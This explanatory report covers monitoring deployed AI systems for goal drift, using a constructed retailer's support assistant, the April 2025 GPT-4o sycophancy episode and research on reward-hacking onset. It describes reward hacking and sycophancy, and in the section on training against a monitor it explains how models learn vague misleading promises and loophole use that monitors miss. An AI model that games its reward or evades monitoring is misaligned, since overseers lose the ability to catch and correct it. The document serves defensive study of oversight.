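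A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner, and some models that rarely hacked at first took it up quickly. Changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate also changed when hacking began, even with the same starting model. Earlier work found the initial rate informative, and Deng and colleagues claim only that it isn't enough on its own.

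Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed. When the researchers used five runs of a recipe to predict the typical onset in five others, they were off by 23.5% on average. For the retailer, this suggests that one harmless trial of a new tuning method doesn't guarantee that the next will be too.

To predict onset better, they built a simulator that tracks the probability of each kind of behaviour instead of the model's billions of parameters. For every problem, it stores the chances of a correct answer, a hack or something else. At each simulated training step, it draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ from these chances and updates them:

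$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the current probability of each behaviour, $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behaviours, $\beta$ adds new tendencies, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. A hack that succeeds on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on others.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight new recipes for the larger one. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of the five real runs. Both methods had zero error for one recipe, probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts, in which case the study records the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%. The researchers also used the simulator to help choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed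 the onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings.

In the runs with visible examples, the hacks that eventually took over were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong answers. An operator who ranks suspicious behaviours only by how common they are today could therefore overlook one that later spreads.

None of the data come from deployment. An assistant with fixed weights has no training steps, so an onset measured in steps can't be used to work out how many weeks a monitor has to give warning. The findings are most relevant to the constructed retailer, which retunes its assistant every week, but even its conditions differ a lot. The researchers knew the loopholes in advance and had tests that identified hacks, while the retailer has to discover what its ratings reward by mistake. In a live service, an alarm set at their threshold of half of all attempts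 would also go off far too late.

The warning against relying on an initial check probably still applies, because the result of repeated tuning depends on the tuning data and chance as well as on the starting model. Operators who retune a system should keep monitoring every version, including those that showed no drift at first. Their seeded tests should also include drift that starts late and then spreads quickly, since a monitor set up to detect only slow changes may not catch it in time.

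## Investigating an alarm and weighing it against performance figures

An alarm shows only that a figure has moved further than usual. Before the retailer in the constructed example concludes that its assistant's goal has drifted, it should check four ordinary explanations in order: faults in the log or the labeller, input shift, authorised changes, and a real gain in skill. The early checks take little effort, and the later ones depend on them. For example, a comparison of case types will be wrong if the log it is based on is wrong.

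### Faults in the log or the labeller

The quickest check is to compare the number of records with the number of conversations. Suppose a software update stops the log from recording repairs and hand-offs, which initially make up 35% of conversations. The assistant still gives 2,000 discounts a week, but the log now holds 6,500 records instead of 10,000, so the measured share of discounts rises from 20% to 31%.

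This count can be difficult when a system runs on many servers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report on its three workshops, lists fragmented logs among the practical barriers to monitoring.

The next step is to relabel some archived conversations to check that the labeller hasn't changed. Companies also change their measurements on purpose. OpenAI has warned, in its work on mental health, that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones" (Georgetown Law, 2025). Anyone who charts these figures over time should mark the date of each change and recalculate the older figures where possible.

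### Input shift

Suppose that 40% of the retailer's cases are complaints about price. At the start, the assistant gives a discount in 45% of these and in one in thirty other cases, so the overall share of discounts is

$$0.40 \times 45\% + 0.60 \times 3.33\% = 20\%$$

If price complaints rise to 70% of cases and the assistant treats each kind of case as before, the share becomes

$$0.70 \times 45\% + 0.30 \times 3.33\% = 32.5\%$$

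This kind of input shift accounts for 12.5 points of the 40-point rise. Even if every customer complained about price, the share would be only 45%, so something else must have contributed to the rise to 60%.

This calculation is an example of stratification, which means comparing behaviour separately within each case type. It can still mislead if the mix of cases within a type changes. Among price complaints, for example, the assistant may nearly always offer a discount to customers who have found the product cheaper elsewhere, but seldom to those complaining about delivery charges. If the first kind became more common, the discount rate for price complaints would rise even though the assistant treated each customer as before. Splitting the category further helps until the groups become too small to compare reliably.

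### Replaying old cases

Replay avoids this problem by giving different versions of the assistant exactly the same cases. The retailer would run the original and current assistants on a random sample of archived cases and another of this week's cases. Suppose the current assistant gives discounts in 80% of price complaints and 13.3% of other cases. The results would then be roughly as follows:

| Constructed shares of discounts | Archived cases (40% price complaints) | This week's cases (70% price complaints) |
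|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 20% | 32.5% |
| Current assistant | 40% | 60% |

The new version adds 20 points on the archived cases and 27.5 points on this week's. The effect is larger this week because the assistant's conduct has changed most on price complaints, which are now more common. How much of the rise is attributed to input shift therefore depends on which set of cases is used to measure the new version's effect, so the retailer should report both comparisons.

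The original assistant's result on archived cases is also a control. If the assistant gave discounts in 30% of them instead of 20%, something other than the retuning must have changed, such as a tool, a product database or a model that a supplier has updated under the same name. With 500 archived cases, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a ten-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The retailer also has to restore the stock levels, prices and policies that applied at the time. Otherwise the assistant may offer a discount only because the spare part is no longer available.

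A model may also behave differently if it recognises a replay as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often adjusted to what they thought an evaluator wanted. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A replay may therefore give the wrong rate for a behaviour but still rank two versions of a model correctly.

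### Authorised changes

If the assistant's behaviour has changed, the retailer should next find out whether somebody asked for the change. A discount campaign, a new warranty policy or an edit to the assistant's instructions could each explain it. The explanation has to fit the size, date and scope of the change. A campaign on kettles that began in March can't explain extra discounts on toasters, or on kettles in February.

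This check depends on good records of changes, which many organisations don't have. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants asked how to keep documentation up to date and how to make sure that suppliers' new features comply with policy before they go live.

The weekly retuning was authorised too, but approving a release does not mean approving everything the new version does. The retailer needs to find out whether anyone decided to give customers more discounts. If someone did, that decision explains the alarm, though the decision may still have been a bad one.

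### Better skill and blind review

The assistant may also have become better at its job. Perhaps the original version offered repairs to customers whose products weren't worth repairing, and the current one has learned to offer money off instead. To test this, the retailer can have experienced staff compare the two versions' replies to the same case. The reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote which reply, and the order of the replies should vary at random in case reviewers tend to prefer the first.

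Suppose reviewers prefer the original version in 120 of 200 cases. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Reviewers should also judge each type of case separately, since the new version may handle price complaints better but broken products worse.

Careful review takes time. After some users complained that GPT-5 was stiffer than GPT-4o, the data-labelling company Surge AI ran a double-blind review in which 490 evaluators spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or nearly an hour on each. Reviewing a finished support conversation should be much quicker, but at five minutes each, 200 cases would still take about 17 hours.

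Blind review removes bias towards a version, but it does not remove a preference for pleasant replies. Staff may like a friendly discount for the same reasons that customers do, so they should judge separately whether a reply would please the customer and whether it would solve the problem. They should see any later record of what happened before making the second judgement.

### Cases in which the proxy and the goal conflict

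A good resolution often earns a good rating too, so the assistant's choice is usually weak evidence of which one it is pursuing. The most informative test cases are those where the best action for the proxy differs from the best action for the goal. For example, a customer of the retailer might report that a kettle has failed under warranty and add that money off the next purchase would be nice. A discount would probably earn the better rating, but only a repair or replacement would fix the problem.

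The retailer should mix these conflict cases with ordinary ones in which the same action serves both. Suppose it writes 100 of each:

| Constructed results | Right resolution in conflict cases | Right resolution in ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 90 | 92 |
| Current assistant, if it follows the proxy more | 55 | 93 |
| Current assistant, if it has lost accuracy | 60 | 63 |
| Current assistant, if it has improved | 96 | 97 |

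An assistant that has only become less accurate should do worse on both kinds of case. A drop in performance on the conflict cases alone, in the direction that ratings reward, is good evidence of goal drift. This evidence is much stronger than ruling out other explanations, because an investigator can always overlook one.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use the same principle in a simulated medical chat. Patients suggest their own diagnoses, some right and some wrong. When a suggestion is right, agreeing with the patient also gives the correct answer, so the two behaviours can be told apart only when the suggestion is wrong.

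Researchers can also find conflict cases in existing records. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, that used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the 11 language models tested still approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average. The community's verdict may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the writer wanted to hear.

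A simpler version needs no correct answer. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked if it agreed, then made the opposite claim in a new conversation. ChatGPT agreed "with part of" the first claim and "broadly" with the second. One pair of answers proves little, since the second claim may have more evidence behind it. The retailer could run a larger test with two versions of each of 100 fault reports, one hinting at a discount and the other at a repair, where policy requires the same resolution for both.

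### Behaviour and outcomes together

An investigation should also compare the behavioural alarm with the outcome metrics. There are four combinations:

| | Behaviour stable | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes healthy** | Probably no new problem, though the metric may have stopped tracking the goal, or both may share an old fault | Learning, input shift, an authorised change, or goal drift that the metric misses |
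| **Outcomes poor** | A change outside the system, such as concept drift, harder cases or a faulty product | Loss of accuracy, a bad release, or goal drift that has begun to lower the metric |

The constructed assistant belongs in the top right if the retailer judges it by ratings, and in the bottom right if the retailer judges it by problems solved. The word "healthy" therefore means little unless the operator says which metric it refers to and whether the system has been trained on that metric.

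Behavioural signals and performance alerts also differ in how much they cost to run and how easily people can act on them. Ground truth here means verified information about what happened to the customer.

| | Behavioural signals | Performance alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Available once a conversation ends | Fast for ratings, slow for solved problems |
| Need for ground truth | None to detect a change, some to judge it | None for ratings, essential for solved problems |
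| False alarms | Harmless changes in cases, products or policy set them off | Seasons, noise and changes in who responds set them off |
| Ease of interpretation | Show what changed, but not whether it is bad | Show that a result got worse, but not why |
| Cost | Labelling, storage, replay and staff time | Low for ratings, high for audits |
| Privacy | Usually need conversation records | Often need only a rating or a payment record |

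Rao and colleagues report problems with both kinds. Workshop participants said that organisations lack baselines and thresholds for deciding when to act on a deviation, and lack good ground truth for measuring performance. One participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. That would pull ratings down, whereas the retailer's ratings are too high, so operators can't assume feedback is biased in a particular direction.

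In the constructed example, the main advantage of behavioural signals is that they give an earlier warning. Suppose the retailer phones 200 random customers a week to ask if their problem is solved. The share who say yes has a standard error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the eventual fall from 71% to 58%, but by week 7, when a CUSUM on the discount share raises an alarm, the fall is only 1.4 points. The calls are still worth making, because they can show whether the extra discounts do harm.

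### When outcome metrics are the better guide

An outcome metric is a better guide than behavioural patterns when it measures the goal itself, is available quickly and is not used to train the system or choose between versions. If an assistant's only job is to issue refunds that staff have approved, the payment system shows within days whether the right customer got the right amount, so a chart of how the assistant phrases its replies adds little.

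An outcome metric is also better at detecting faults outside the system. Suppose the manufacturer starts supplying defective spare parts, and the success rate of repairs falls from 77.5% to 40%. Repairs make up a quarter of resolutions at the start, so the share of problems solved falls by more than nine points. The assistant still offers repairs to the same customers as before, so entropy, distance and responsiveness don't change, and only an outcome metric can reveal the fault.

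Outcome metrics also suit systems whose behaviour changes constantly for good reasons. An assistant for a shop that replaces most of its products every month may never behave consistently enough to provide a baseline. Its operators may get more from checking outcomes on a small random sample than from explaining a behavioural alarm every week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI release in April 2025 shows what can happen when good performance figures conflict with people's doubts about a model's behaviour. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users in harmful ways. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

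OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the weight of each one affects the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

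This was an early assessment, and the published account doesn't include a test with the thumbs-up signal removed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is more definite and calls the case reward hacking. That reading is plausible, but OpenAI's evidence can't establish that this one signal played such a large role.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

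OpenAI's staff also tried each model by hand, in sessions they called "vibe checks". Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

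OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

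OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only indirect measures or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

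In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025). This should help when users come to regret a model's advice, but less when they never find out that it was bad.

The study in *Science* makes the good A/B result less surprising. The Decoder reports that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet they consistently preferred such models. A preference test would therefore tend to favour the behaviour OpenAI wanted to avoid.

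In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI overruled qualitative warnings because its metrics looked good, but this does not show that a statistical monitor would have caught the change. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how varied the replies were or how much they differed from the previous version's. A monitor that counted topics or types of task might have detected nothing unusual, because a model can flatter people on any topic. One that counted flattering replies might have worked, but someone would have had to choose that measure in advance.

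### What OpenAI has since reported

In the GPT-5 system card, a safety report released in August 2025, OpenAI claimed significant advances in reducing sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but OpenAI called the second result preliminary. A fall of about 70% doesn't show how much sycophancy remains, since it could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

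In October 2025, OpenAI published results for conversations with people in distress. It had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reported that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. It also created new test sets, graded by language models, and used them to compare the August and October versions of its default model. Testing both versions on the same questions makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't show whether the graders are right.

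Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports later figures from OpenAI itself, in which newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers have also found improvement. A group from City University of New York and King's College London, for example, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. However, a model could give fewer harmful replies about self-harm without becoming less flattering in everyday conversation, or the reverse.

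### Responding in proportion to the evidence

Operators should decide what to do about an alarm before one goes off. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". For the retailer, a plan could have four levels:

- **Closer sampling.** After a first alarm that survives the check for faults, staff read more conversations of the types that have changed.
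- **Narrower scope.** If replay confirms that the assistant's conduct has changed and nobody authorised it, a person approves every discount for a broken product.
- **A held release.** If blind review or the conflict cases suggest that the change is harmful, the retailer stops the weekly retuning and keeps the next version back.
- **Reversion.** If customers are being harmed, or the evidence of drift is strong, the retailer returns to the last version that people checked and accepted.

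Serious harm justifies skipping levels. A few confirmed false promises of refunds should be enough reason to take the assistant off refunds the same day, even if they affect only a small group.

Reversion has a cost, because the new version may be better. Let $p$ be the probability that the drift is real, $L$ the number of additional problems that the new version leaves unsolved each week if it is, and $G$ the number of additional problems it solves each week if it isn't. Reverting during the investigation makes sense when

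$$pL > (1-p)\,G \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{G}{L+G}$$

Suppose $G$ is 300. In week 7 of the constructed example, the drift leaves about 140 additional problems unsolved each week, so the retailer should revert only if it is at least 68% sure. By the end of the year, the drift leaves 1,300 additional problems unsolved each week, and the retailer needs to be only 19% sure. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats all unsolved problems as equally serious and ignores the work of switching. Still, it shows why a retailer that investigates late has to act on weaker evidence.

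To revert, the retailer also needs a stored copy of the earlier version that still works with current products and tools. OpenAI's quick change to the system prompt is a useful precedent, since it reduced the harm during the slower rollback.

Releasing a new version in stages limits the damage in advance, as long as somebody checks the results before each increase. But even a small stage can reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a release to 1% of them would have reached five million.

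### Why a monitor loses value as a training target

Every monitor misses some bad behaviour. If developers respond to an alarm by training the system until the alarm stops, the training favours whatever bad behaviour the monitor misses.

Suppose 10% of the assistant's conversations contain a misleading promise. The retailer's monitor recognises blunt promises, which occur in 9% of conversations, but misses vaguer ones, which occur in 1%. The retailer then penalises the assistant whenever the monitor fires. Customers still reward misleading promises, so the assistant learns to make vague ones:

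| Constructed figures | Before training against the monitor | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with blunt promises | 9% | 0.5% |
| Conversations with vague promises | 1% | 6% |
| All misleading promises | 10% | 6.5% |
| Share of them that the monitor catches | 90% | 8% |

The number of alarms falls by 94%, but the number of misleading promises falls by only about a third. The same monitor was accurate before the training, but the training changed the assistant it was monitoring.

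Wong and colleagues found this kind of evasion in experiments published in November 2026. They trained a small language model on tasks with loopholes and penalised it when a monitor detected it using one. The model often learned to exploit loopholes in ways that the monitor missed. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training. It mattered more whether the monitor's mistakes followed a pattern that the model could learn. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed loophole use more but were also more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor.

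Some of the more carefully designed interventions that Wong and colleagues tested worked well, and they don't conclude that developers should never train against a monitor. But once developers have trained a system against a monitor, a lack of alarms from that monitor is only weak evidence that the system behaves well. The retailer would need a second monitor, based on different evidence, to find out whether it does.

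The measures of narrowing and distance have the same weakness. If the retailer rewarded high entropy, the assistant could earn the reward by choosing resolutions at random. If it penalised distance from the original mix of resolutions, the assistant could restore the mix while giving repairs to the wrong customers. A better response to an alarm is to correct its cause, for instance by replacing the thumbs-up reward with one based on solved problems. The retailer can then check the result with signals that were not used in the correction.

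### The cost and maturity of monitoring

Companies that monitor AI agents have to pay for storage, computing and staff. In the opinion article *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that companies can't afford to keep and process every reasoning step and tool call of a busy agent. They also point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

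They recommend recording less detail where the risk is low and monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily. Anthropic used a layered approach to cut the computing overhead of its classifiers, which look for violations of its rules, from 23% to about 1%. It ran a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. For illustration, if a light check adds 0.5% overhead and passes 2% of traffic to a check with 23% overhead, the total overhead is 0.96%. The risk is that anything the first check misses never reaches the second.

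If the retailer needs only overall shares, a simpler way to save money is to label a random sample of 1,000 conversations a week. This estimates the share of discounts with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, at a tenth of the labelling cost. The sample is big enough to detect a large general change, but too small for many rare case types or small groups of customers.

According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, making a model's reasoning easier to monitor at a given level of capability can require more computing each time the model runs. Operators may therefore have to choose between a model that needs less computing and one that is easier to supervise.

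The methods are also immature. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in its *Technical primer* that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of leading models before release, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

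Those findings mainly concern monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning to stop it before it does harm. The warning applies less directly to the simplest behavioural measures, such as counting a support assistant's discounts, because they don't depend on whether the assistant's written reasoning is honest. It applies more to investigations, in which staff may rely on a language model to judge conversations or on the assistant's own explanation of why it offered a discount. Checking a payment record or phoning the customer takes longer, but doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the assistant's explanation.
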